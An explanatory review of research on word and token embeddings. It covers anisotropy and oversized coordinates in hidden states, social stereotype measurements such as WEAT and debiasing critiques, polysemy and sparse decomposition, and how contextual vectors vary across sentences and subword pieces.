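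The gains were small. On SimLex-999, GloVe's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.45. It also rose on five of the six other word lists, but fell from 0.77 to 0.74 on the sixth, a short list called RG65. Accuracy on analogies improved by only 0.4 points. Mu and Viswanath attribute the small gain to the subtraction in the analogy method, which already cancels some of the shared part.

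### Why rare tokens end up close together

*Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) reported a stronger form of crowding. When a model with tied input and output tables is trained to predict text, especially on a large data set, most of its word vectors end up in a narrow cone.

This can happen because each training step pulls the correct token's output row toward the hidden state and pushes the other rows away. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so its row is pushed away from nearly every hidden state. If the hidden states share a common direction, the rows of all the rare tokens move in the opposite direction.

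Suppose two rare tokens start with the opposite rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the hidden states cluster around (1, 1). If many small corrections subtract a total of (3, 3) from each row, the rows end at (−2, −4) and (−4, −2). Their cosine similarity rises from −1 to 0.8, although the tokens may have nothing in common except being rare. Each correction shrinks as the token's predicted probability falls, but it never quite reaches zero. This doesn't happen to common tokens because they are often the right answer, which moves each one's row toward the hidden states of its own contexts.

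Gao and colleagues added a penalty for high cosine similarity to the training objective. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that crowding can still occur under certain conditions despite this penalty.

Frequency also affects the length of the rows. Lopardo and colleagues plotted row length against token frequency in the two versions of OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps. In the tied table and the separate output table, rows got longer with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then shorter. In the separate input table, nearly all rows still had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0 because training had barely moved them from their starting values. Papadimitriou and Prince, however, followed Pythia and OLMo for much longer and saw input rows of similar frequency rank drift together.

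### A few oversized coordinates in the hidden states

Crowding works differently in hidden states. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another transformer from 2019. For each layer, they averaged the cosine similarity of 500,000 random token pairs, a measure Ethayarajh introduced in 2019. The average was 0.89 in GPT-2's last layer, compared with 0.13 for word2vec and 0.10 for GloVe.

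Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so each coordinate's contribution can be calculated. In GPT-2's last layer, 3 of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97 percent of the average similarity. In one XLNet layer, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99 percent. No coordinate dominated in word2vec or GloVe.

In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate makes otherwise unrelated vectors point in nearly the same direction. That coordinate averages 180, while the others average about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.77. Two vectors that share the value 180 and are otherwise unrelated have a dot product of about 32,400. Each vector's squared length is about 460 more than that, so their cosine similarity is about 0.99.

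These coordinates also determine which pairs look more similar than others. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest ones and measured how much of the variation in the original similarities the rest explained. After they removed three from GPT-2's last layer, the rest explained 23 percent. After they removed one from BERT's second-to-last layer, the rest explained 5 percent. After the same removals in the input layers, the rest explained more than 99 percent in both models, so the oversized coordinates develop in the layers above the embedding table.

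Setting the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the models' predictions. The mismatch between these coordinates' effects on similarity and on predictions was smaller in BERT. The coordinates often have extreme values for full stops and for the first token of a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, first tokens from different texts have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens in other positions.

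The best fix was standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its standard deviation. Subtracting the average alone did little for the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because their largest coordinates also vary a lot. For example, a coordinate that is 100 for half the tokens and −100 for the other half has an average of zero, so subtracting the average leaves it just as dominant.

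To test standardization, Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences and compared the similarities of 4,577 word pairs with human ratings. Standardization improved the match in every layer except BERT's early ones, and the late layers then did about as well as the middle ones, or better. Much of the apparent loss of information about word meaning in late layers, which earlier studies had reported, came from the similarity measure.

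### Does self-attention cause crowding?

Crowding also appears in models without a long list of rare tokens, which suggests that rare tokens are not its only cause. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found it in language models that build their vectors from characters and in transformers trained on data other than text, and concluded that it is inherent to transformers. An earlier version, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), also studied transformer layers with random weights. It links crowding to sharp attention, in which one token receives nearly all the weight, and suggests that a redesigned attention operation could produce sharp weights without distorting the hidden states. The experiment with random weights does not show how training changes crowding.

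According to Lopardo and colleagues, *Anisotropy is not inherent to transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) found less crowding in the Pythia models, which have separate input and output tables, than in models that use one table for both.

The two results are compatible if attention makes crowding easy but not inevitable. Pythia is a normal transformer, so its low crowding counts against the strong claim in Godey's title. The character-based models count against the idea that rare tokens are the only cause. Pythia may be less crowded because it has separate input and output tables, so the pushes on rare tokens reach only the output table. It may also be because GPT-2 and BERT add a learned position vector to each token, while Pythia mostly encodes position by rotating queries and keys. Timkey and van Schijndel's finding about first tokens makes position a plausible cause, but comparing model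 families can't separate its effect from that of tying the input and output tables.

Different measures of crowding can also disagree. Average cosine similarity can depend on a single coordinate and on how many full stops and first tokens are in the sample. Mu and Viswanath used a different score. They summed e^(c·v) over all word vectors v for each direction c of length 1, then divided the smallest sum by the largest. The score is 1 when the vectors are spread perfectly evenly in all directions. Word2vec scored 0.7 and GloVe 0.065, so GloVe looks far more crowded. But the estimate from vector lengths gives similar average cosine similarities, about 0.11 for word2vec and 0.14 for this set of GloVe vectors, which is not the set that Timkey and van Schijndel tested. The gap in scores is probably due to length. GloVe's vectors are about four times as long as word2vec's, and multiplying all vectors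 by four changes this score but leaves every cosine the same.

### Input tables in 2026

Three studies report the average cosine similarity between rows of the uncorrected input table. Luisto measured it in older models, Shravan in six recent ones, and Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLaCO*, in eight models while developing a new text generation method.

| Model | One table for input and output? | Average cosine similarity |
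|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (no capitals) | yes | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa-large | yes | 0.32 |
| GPT-2 small | yes | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa-base | yes | 0.02 |
| SmolLM2-135M | yes | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | yes | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 1B | yes | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 0.01 |

Across the eight tables that Jia and colleagues measured, the average cosine similarity ranged from 0.016 to 0.030, and at least 94.8 percent of pairs had a similarity between −0.1 and 0.1. Their sample has no very small models, and two of the eight are versions of Qwen3-8B with nearly identical results.

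Guha scored 45 models by adding two standard deviations to the average cosine similarity. Fourteen scored above 0.2, and the other 31 scored below 0.1. Within the Qwen3 family, the 4-billion-parameter model, which ties its input and output embedding tables, scored 0.208, and the 8-billion-parameter model, which doesn't, scored 0.060. Jia's average and standard deviation for the 8-billion-parameter model give the same score.

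Tying doesn't fully explain the crowding, because the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has tied tables and scored only 0.074. The number of coordinates per row doesn't fully explain it either, since TinyLlama 1.1B and Llama 3.2 1B both have 2,048 but scored 0.063 and 0.282. Separate input tables may be less crowded partly because their rows start out random, and so nearly at right angles, and training moves them slowly.

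Shravan reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has about 60 times as much anisotropy as the next model. That ratio compares the lengths of the models' average vectors, 21.99 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.35 for Llama 3.2, and leaves out SmolLM2, whose average vector has a length of 2.18. The length of the average vector also depends on how long the rows are, so it is a poor measure of their angles. The average cosine similarity in GPT-OSS-120B is only 0.05, lower than in Llama 3.2. Guha still places the model among the crowded ones, with a score of 0.230. Together, the 0.05 and the 0.230 imply that its cosine similarities vary widely around a low average.

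All these figures describe embedding tables. Guha assumes that the hidden states in the layers above obey similar limits but calls this a hypothesis, so an input table free of crowding and frequency sorting doesn't guarantee that the hidden states are too.

### Comparing tokens by cosine similarity

The same cosine similarity can mean different things in different models. A value of 0.3 between two input rows is low in BERT-base, where three quarters of all pairs score above 0.38, but high in Qwen3-8B, where the average token has fewer than one neighbour above 0.3 in the whole vocabulary. Anyone who quotes a similarity should therefore also give the average for random pairs in the same model and layer.

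Input tables usually need at least their average row subtracted, as Shravan did before searching for neighbours. Hidden states need standardization, using averages and standard deviations from a large sample of text. Without such a sample, one can replace each coordinate with its rank within the vector and correlate the ranks. In Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, using ranks helped in every layer, though often less than standardization.

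Even when corrected, cosine similarity differs from the model's own score for a token because it ignores vector length. The model's score is a dot product, so doubling the length of a token's output row doubles its score. In OLMo-1B, that length varies with the token's frequency.

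## Did the social stereotypes measured in word vectors carry over?

Researchers first measured stereotypes in static vectors, using cosine similarity, and found them strong and consistent. The same tests gave contradictory results on BERT and GPT. With current models, researchers mostly measure stereotyping in the models' answers, and find little when a question names a social group and more when it only hints at one.

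### A gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied the word2vec vectors that Google had trained on news. Analogy arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ?" with "homemaker". This is weaker evidence of a stereotype than it seems, because the method excludes the words in the question and so could not have returned "computer programmer".

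Their other measurements don't depend on that rule. They subtracted the vectors in ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and found that a single direction accounts for most of the variation in the ten differences. A gender-neutral word should have a cosine similarity near 0 with this direction. For 327 occupations, the average size of the similarity was 0.08, while two random directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05. Although the similarities were small, the occupations nearest "she" on the line from "he" to "she" included "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those nearest "he" included "skipper", "philosopher" and "architect". An occupation's position on this line had a correlation of 0.51 with how many of ten American raters called it stereotyped, and of 0.81 with its position in GloVe vectors trained on web text.

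Counting word pairs would have missed some of these stereotypes. "Male nurse" is several times as frequent as "female nurse" because writers tend to leave out what readers already assume. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to the female words because it depends on all the words that appear near "nurse".

### The association test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a psychological test. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words as fast as they can, and they are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. The Word Embedding Association Test replaces reaction time with cosine similarity. For each flower or insect w, it computes an association:

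s(w) = average cosine with the pleasant words − average cosine with the unpleasant words

The effect size d then compares the two groups:

d = (average s of the flowers − average s of the insects) / standard deviation of s over all the flowers and insects

Here is a small example with invented similarities:

| Word | Average cosine, pleasant | Average cosine, unpleasant | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
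| tulip | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| wasp | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| flea | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 |

The flowers' associations average 0.15 and the insects' average −0.10, a difference of 0.25. The standard deviation of the four associations is 0.135, so d is 1.86. It reaches its maximum of 2 only when all flowers have one value and all insects another. Because the difference is divided by the standard deviation, d measures how cleanly the groups separate, not how far apart they are. If all four associations were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.86.

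Caliskan and colleagues used word lists from published psychology experiments to test for the same associations in GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The effect size was 1.50 for associating flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. It was 1.41 for European American names with pleasant words and African American names with unpleasant ones, and 1.81 for male names with career words and female names with family words. All ten tests gave results in the same direction as the human ones. The effect sizes can't be compared with those from people, because they are based on variation among words rather than among people.

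The vectors also reflected actual employment. An occupation's association with female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in that occupation in the United States in 2015. The vectors therefore reflected both the labour market and stereotypes about it, and the test cannot separate the two.

### Taking the direction out

Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to repair the vectors. If g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, the repair replaces the vector w of every gender-neutral word with

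w − (w·g) g

and rescales the result to length 1. Words that have a gender by definition, such as "grandmother", keep their gender component. A second step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word is equally close to both. Raters had judged 19 percent of 150 automatically generated she-he analogies to be stereotyped, and after the repair they judged 6 percent to be. Scores on standard similarity and analogy tests barely changed.

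Gonen and Goldberg (2019) replied in *Lipstick on a Pig* that this repair mostly hides the stereotype. Suppose the first coordinate is gender, "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), "receptionist" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "captain" is (−0.6, 0, 0.8). After the repair, "nurse" and "receptionist" are both (0, 1, 0), and "captain" is (0, 0, 1). None of the words has a gender component any more, but the two jobs associated with women are still close together and far from "captain".

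Real vectors behave similarly. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly toward each gender and sorted their repaired vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original lean for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before the repair. A classifier trained on 1,000 repaired vectors predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9 percent accuracy, down from 98.3 percent. They also tested a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users could then drop, and its clusters still matched for 85.6 percent of the words.

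Some of this grouping comes from subject matter. The words with the strongest gender lean include "breastfeeding" and "bra" on the female side and "training camp" and "teammates" on the male side, and these would separate in any good set of vectors. The practical objection still holds, because a program that screens job applications could learn to prefer words from one cluster without using a word for a man or a woman.

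### Text, vectors and answers

A stereotype can be present in the training text, in a model's vectors or in its answers. Static vectors compress the text's co-occurrence counts, so the stereotypes in the vectors are nearly the same as those in the text. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) also reports evidence of bias in text corpora. Current models learn from web text too, so their training data probably still contains these stereotypes.

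A transformer computes its vectors through many layers, so an association in the training text may not make two hidden states close to each other. Developers usually train a chat model further on how to respond, which can change its answers without removing an association from its vectors. Evidence about the text, the vectors and the answers therefore has to be considered separately.

### One word, many vectors

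Researchers running the association test on a transformer have to decide which of a word's many vectors to use. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) put each word into simple sentences such as "This is Katie" and "There is love", and compared vectors for the whole sentences. On male and female names with career and family words, the effect size was 1.74 for averaged GloVe vectors, 0.35 for GPT, 0.08 for BERT and −0.38 for ELMo.

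May and colleagues warned against taking these low scores as evidence that newer models had fewer stereotypes, since the test can detect a bias but can't show that there is none. Some results also made little sense. In BERT, female names or terms were clearly associated with the arts when the contrast was mathematics, but not when it was science. The researchers suspected that the sentences were less neutral than intended, or that cosine similarity was a poor measure for these models.

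Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, avoided cosine similarity by using BERT's training task of filling in hidden words. They hid the first word of "he is a programmer" and recorded the probability p that BERT gave to "he". Then they hid "programmer" as well and recorded the new probability of "he", called the prior. The association is

log (p / prior)

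and the bias score is the association for "he" minus the association for "she". Suppose "programmer" raises the probability of "he" from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers that of "she" from 0.1 to 0.05. The associations are log 2 and log 0.5, or 0.69 and −0.69, and the score is 1.39. Dividing by the prior corrects for "he" being the more likely word in such sentences generally.

On careers and family, this method gave an effect size of 1.13, while the cosine test on BERT gave 0.50, which was not statistically significant. But the two tests also used different words. Kurita and colleagues replaced the first names with common words such as "he", "she" and "women", partly because names made the sentences ungrammatical. Names were also a problem for the cosine test, because only five of the African American names were in BERT's vocabulary. When Kurita and colleagues cut the word lists to match, even GloVe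 no longer showed a significant racial association.

Their scores for job titles and character traits are also hard to interpret. BERT associated 88.5 percent of 1,000 highly paid job titles more strongly with "he" than with "she". It did the same for 80 percent of positive traits and 79 percent of negative ones. Part of the score therefore seems to be a general lean toward "he" that dividing by the prior did not remove.

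In *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, Guo and Caliskan (2020) replaced the artificial sentences with 10,000 contexts sampled from 500 million Reddit comments, because a stereotype can appear in one sentence and not in another. They computed a distribution of effect sizes and pooled it into one average. BERT completed "Men excel in" with "science" and "Women excel in" with "sports", but completed both "is known for his" and "is known for her" with "wit". The pooled effects were largest in ELMo, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. The strongest effects involved groups defined by both race and gender, such as African American women.

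Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, reran these methods on the same models and two newer ones, OPT and BLOOM. They traced ELMo's odd scores to a programming error. The original code had used vectors computed from the letters of a word instead of the token's contextual vectors. With the error fixed, ELMo's career and family score changed from −0.38 to 1.38. Their scores for the same test across methods were:

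| Vector used | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence, simple sentences | 1.38 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Single word, simple sentences | 1.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Single word, many Reddit contexts | 1.43 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

ELMo's measured stereotyping is the same whichever sentences are used, while OPT's ranges from mild to strong depending on the sentences. In BERT, scores from sentence vectors and word vectors had a correlation of −0.44 across eight tests, although the two methods differ only in which vector they take. When BERT split a word into pieces, using the first piece, the last piece or the average made no difference. Kurita's probability method was also unstable. When Husse and Spitz repeated it with the shortened word lists, the career score was 0.54 instead of about 1.1, and it rose to 1.00 with the full lists.

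Tests of BERT, GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM all used hidden states from the last layer, where a few oversized coordinates can dominate cosine similarity. The low scores for GPT-2 may therefore reflect the measure as much as the model. According to *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026), some researchers now project the hidden states onto a few meaningful directions before measuring associations, to reduce this distortion.

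### What current models answer

Guo and Caliskan had access to GPT-3 but could not test it, because OpenAI's interface did not return the hidden states. Most commercial models have the same limitation, so researchers turned the association test into a prompt. In the version by Bai and others, described in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the model receives a list of words and must write one of two names, such as "Ben" or "Julia", after each. The score is the sum of the shares of words in each category that received the stereotyped name, minus 1.

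If a model gives "Ben" to 6 of 8 career words and "Julia" to 7 of 8 family words, its score is 0.75 + 0.875 − 1 = 0.625. A model that writes "Ben" after every word scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so a general preference for one name cancels out. Like d, the score is a poor measure of how strong the association is. The model has to choose a name even if it barely prefers one, so a slight but consistent preference could produce a score of 1.

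Bai and others used association tests to find systematic stereotypes in models that showed little bias when asked directly. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports that, as models and their training data grow, stereotyping falls when models judge their own biased statements but rises on an association test.

*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) shows a similar gap in question answering. Its questions hint at a person's social group through a characteristic instead of a label or a name. When the text didn't give enough information to answer, all eight open-weight models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, gave more stereotyped answers to the hints than to explicit labels. The median gap in bias score was 0.25. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest score on the hinted questions, 0.39, compared with 0.23 for the much smaller Mistral-7B. The commercial models, which included GPT-5-mini and Claude-4.5-Haiku, had almost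 no bias when the group was explicit. They often answered hinted questions when they should have abstained, but their choices were less stereotyped than the open-weight models' choices.

The pattern resembles what Gonen and Goldberg found in repaired static vectors, which lost their direct link to gender words but kept their links through other words. However, explicit mention does not always reduce bias. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) applies the prompt test to models including GPT-5.1 and Claude-4.5-Sonnet. It cites earlier work in which models gave more biased responses when the prompt named a language variety.

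Test conditions also affect the results. Letting a model reason before it answers lowers its score on some association tests, as the title of *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* indicates, and the Straattaal researchers kept reasoning to a minimum. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) found associations in some models but not others under controlled conditions, and cautioned that neutral-looking answers do not prove that a model is unbiased.

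### Do associations predict behaviour?

Kurita and colleagues ran an early test of whether these stereotypes carried over, using a program that relied on BERT's vectors to decide which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. The program more often failed to link a female pronoun to anyone when the topic leaned male by their score, but the correlation was only 0.21.

Later studies disagree on whether measured bias predicts a model's behavior. According to *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025), Bai and others reported that their prompt test correlates strongly with measures based on embeddings and predicts a model's decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) concludes that associations with status do not reliably predict decisions. It also cites a 2021 comparison of hundreds of trained models that found no reliable correlation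 between bias measured inside a model and bias in the tasks it performed. Meade and others found in 2022 that methods that lowered scores on stereotype tests could also change how well the model handled language, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that the stereotype is gone.

A correlation between two scores is indirect evidence, since both depend on the words and prompts chosen. Kozlowski and colleagues used a more direct method, changing the row for "winter" and observing the model's answers, but they did not measure how much the associations between social groups and jobs or traits affect a decision about a person.

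## What does context add that a fixed vector cannot hold?

A static vector for "bank" is the same in every sentence, so it has to represent both lenders and riverbanks. It preserves more of the separate senses than one might expect, but it can't record which one a given sentence uses. Stereotype scores for the same transformer, by contrast, changed with the sentences around a word.

### How one vector mixes several senses

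Suppose someone labelled every "bank" in a corpus as bank₁ (a lender) or bank₂ (a riverbank) and trained a separate vector for each. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, showed that the ordinary vector for the unlabelled word is roughly a weighted sum of the two:

v(bank) ≈ α v(bank₁) + β v(bank₂)

The weights α and β are each sense's share of the occurrences. If bank₁ has the vector (1, 0), bank₂ has (0, 1), and 80 percent of the occurrences refer to lenders, the vector for "bank" is (0.8, 0.2). Its cosine similarity is 0.97 with the lender sense and 0.24 with the riverbank sense, so its nearest neighbours are mostly words about money.

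The proof assumes a simplified model of text in which each short passage has a topic vector, and the most likely words are those whose vectors have a high dot product with it. In this model, a word's vector is approximately the average of the vectors of the words around it, multiplied by a matrix that is the same for every word. If 80 percent of the passages containing "bank" concern lenders, those passages have 80 percent of the weight in the average, and multiplying by the matrix keeps that proportion.

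To test this, Arora and colleagues made artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with one new token throughout Wikipedia, and trained a vector for that token. With up to 1,000 pairs, the GloVe vectors for these tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the sums that the theory predicts. With 30,000 pairs, which merged about 90 percent of the vocabulary, the average was 0.77. The match was looser for real ambiguous words, whose vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.76 with the closest combination of sense vectors built from dictionary entries.

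Knowing that a vector is a sum does not reveal its parts, since infinitely many pairs of vectors add up to (0.8, 0.2). Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by making different words share parts. Their method, sparse coding, looks for about 2,000 directions such that each word's vector is close to a weighted sum of at most five of them. There are far fewer directions than words, so "tie" has to share its clothing direction with "trousers" and "blouse". For "tie", the method found the clothing direction, two about sports results, one about wires and, mistakenly, one about opera singers. For "spring", it found directions near "months", "suspension", "flower", "creek" and "humid".

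They also gave the method 200 ambiguous words, each with 20 candidate senses, some of which belonged to other words. When it chose four senses per word, 65 percent of its choices were right, and it found 75 percent of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native English speakers did about as well.

Rare senses are harder to recover from a fixed vector. Allowing more than five directions per word mostly added noise, because small components are hard to tell apart from noise. A sense that makes up 1 percent of a word's uses contributes about 1 percent of the sum that forms the word's vector, so it probably cannot be recovered.

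A fixed vector also doesn't show which sense of a word applies in a given sentence. Arora and colleagues used the surrounding words to estimate which of the word's directions applied. The resulting vectors correlated at 0.65 with human ratings of word pairs shown in context, compared with 0.62 for skip-gram and 0.57 for GloVe, both of which give a word the same vector in every context.

### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

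Researchers now apply the same kind of decomposition to the hidden states of large models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. Sparse coding searches for the best weights separately for each vector, while an autoencoder computes them in one pass, which makes it practical for the many hidden states a model produces. The directions may represent things other than word senses, since a hidden state also contains information about grammar, topic and anything else that helps the model make its next prediction.

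*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reconstructions by sparse autoencoders explained 80 to 90 percent of the variance in hidden states from nearly every model component tested, and about 95 percent for the input tables of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. But autoencoders for a Pythia-70M with random weights explained about as much variance as those for the trained model, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that the directions they find mean anything. Arora's artificial words are a stronger test because the right answer was known in advance.

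### How much a word's vector changes between sentences

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how far ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 depart from giving each word a single vector. The input was sentences in which the same words recur. For example, "dog" appears in one sentence about a panda dog on a road and in another about a dog trying to get bacon off its back.

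The self-similarity of a word in a given layer is the average cosine similarity between its vectors in different sentences. If "dog" appears three times and the three pairs of vectors have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, its self-similarity is 0.7. A static vector is the same in every sentence, so its self-similarity is always 1. Because crowding among the vectors in a layer raises all similarities, Ethayarajh subtracted the average similarity between random words in the same layer. If that average is 0.5, the adjusted score for "dog" is 0.2.

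The second measure, maximum explainable variance, is the largest share of the variance in a word's vectors that lies along any single direction. Ethayarajh adjusted it for crowding in the same way.

| | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same word in different sentences | identical in the input layer, less alike in higher layers | less alike in higher layers | less alike in higher layers, almost unrelated in the last |
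| Different words in one sentence | more alike in higher layers | less alike in higher layers, but still more than random words | no more alike than random words in most layers |
| Variance along one direction, unadjusted | under 5% in all layers | under 5% in all layers | about 30% in layers 2 to 11 |
| Variance along one direction, adjusted | under 5% in all layers | under 5% in all layers | under 5% in all layers |

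Vectors varied most for words that appear in every kind of sentence, rather than for words with many senses. In ELMo, these were "and", "of", "'s", "the" and "to". Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of contexts a word appears in drives the variation in its vectors, and that the models do not pick a vector from a short list of senses for each word.

Word senses still affect the vectors. Kutuzov and others found that ELMo's vectors for ambiguous words such as "cell" form clusters that match the words' meanings, according to *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024). ELMo's second layer had also done fairly well at labelling word senses. These results are compatible with Ethayarajh's if the vectors form a cluster for each sense and vary widely within each cluster.

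### What the 5 percent figure measures

Ethayarajh took the figure of under 5 percent to mean that a static vector would be a poor replacement for contextual ones even in the best case. This is probably too strong, because the figure seems to describe only the variation around a word's average vector, not the average itself.

Suppose a word has the vectors (3, 1), (3, −1), (4, 0) and (2, 0) in four sentences. Their average, (3, 0), has a squared length of 9, which is 90 percent of the four vectors' mean squared length of 10. The other 10 percent comes from deviations from the average. These spread equally over two directions, so no single direction explains more than half of that variation. If the deviations spread over hundreds of directions, the best one might explain only a few percent of it, although the average would still approximate every vector well.

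Ethayarajh's calculation appears to have subtracted the average vector, judging by the paper's own figures. In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, even random words have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6. For vectors of similar length, one direction must then account for at least 60 percent of their squared length, but the reported figure for GPT-2 is only 30 percent.

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira split each token's vectors as in the example. The mean squared length equals the squared length of the average vector plus the variance around it. In BERT's sixth layer, the average accounts for 83 percent of the mean squared length for "winked" and 49 percent for "once", which is much more common and appears in more varied contexts. All tokens share part of each average, so these percentages overstate what a fixed vector could record about the particular word.

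They also computed how much of the total variance comes from differences between occurrences of the same token rather than between different tokens. This share rose with depth in every model, across 12 million vectors from two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. That confirms Ethayarajh's result about self-similarity with far more data, though all six models have fewer than a billion parameters.

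Ethayarajh also built static vectors out of contextual ones, representing each word by the single direction that best fits its contextual vectors. The static vectors from BERT's first layer beat both GloVe and fastText on six of nine standard tests. The comparison may overstate BERT's advantage, because GloVe scored only 0.19 on SimLex-999 in Ethayarajh's tests but 0.41 in Mu and Viswanath's. Lenci and colleagues averaged BERT's vectors instead and found that ordinary static vectors did better on most tests.

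### Newer models and the shift from noun to verb

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) found similar evidence in a more recent model, Llama 3.2 1B. It estimated how much information the model's hidden states hold at a given token position and found more in deeper layers.

If context always changed vectors in the same way, a static table could nearly keep up. Turning any noun into a verb might add one fixed vector, as the parallelogram theory of analogy would have it. "Walk" as a verb would then need only the vector for "walk" plus a vector for "verb". Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, checked this by averaging a word's hidden states in each grammatical class and splitting each average into four parts:

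average for "walk" as a verb = overall average + "walk" part + verb part + remainder

A single coordinate might average 1 for "walk" as a noun, 3 for "walk" as a verb, 2 for "dance" as a noun and 6 for "dance" as a verb. The overall average is 3, "walk" averages 1 below it, and verbs average 1.5 above it. Adding these parts gives 3.5 for "walk" as a verb, but the actual average is 3, which leaves a remainder of −0.5. In six pretrained transformers, such remainders appeared consistently and grew across the layers.

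Part of this growth may come from the networks rather than from language. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages in which the word and class effects add. Nonlinear networks still developed a remainder, which was distinguishable from zero in 45 percent of runs, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. But it was typically under 1 percent of the representation.

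### Words split over several tokens

Context also has to supply the meaning of words that have no vector of their own. Llama-2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and none of these tokens' vectors can mean "north" or "east".

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama-2-7B puts words back together after they have been split into pieces. They gave it 10,000 split words and as many nonwords, made by shuffling the pieces of real ones. A simple classifier tried to separate the two groups by comparing the hidden state of each item's last piece with the nearest known examples. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first layers and reached 89 percent at layer 13. When the classifier used the second-to-last piece instead, it reached only 61 percent, so the model distinguishes words from nonwords mainly once the word is complete.

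They also split words that have their own row in the input table (for example, "cats" into "ca" and "ts") and compared the hidden state of the last piece with every row. At layer 15, the best match was the row for the whole word in more than 80 percent of cases. For misspelled words, which also break into pieces, the best match was the row for the correctly spelled word in about 40 percent of cases.

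Kaplan and colleagues used another test for words that have no row of their own in the embedding matrix. They took the hidden state of the word's last piece and inserted it, as if it were an input vector, into a prompt with an instruction to repeat a word. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the whole word 64 percent of the time. For 22.6 percent of the words, it failed with hidden states from every layer.

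Much of a split word's whole-word representation comes from the feed-forward networks. When Kaplan and colleagues deleted the few feed-forward updates that matched the whole word, the share of split words that reappeared in the hidden states fell from 85 to 18 percent, while deleting random updates had little effect. When the researchers split a country's name and asked Llama-2-7B for its capital, the model was right 88 percent of the time with no deletions, 74 percent after random deletions and 41 percent after targeted ones.

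As the last token of a word takes on the meaning of the whole word, it becomes harder to recover the individual tokens from its vector. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify the current token and the tokens before it. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers for the last tokens of split words and of names such as "Star Wars", but much less for earlier tokens in a name.

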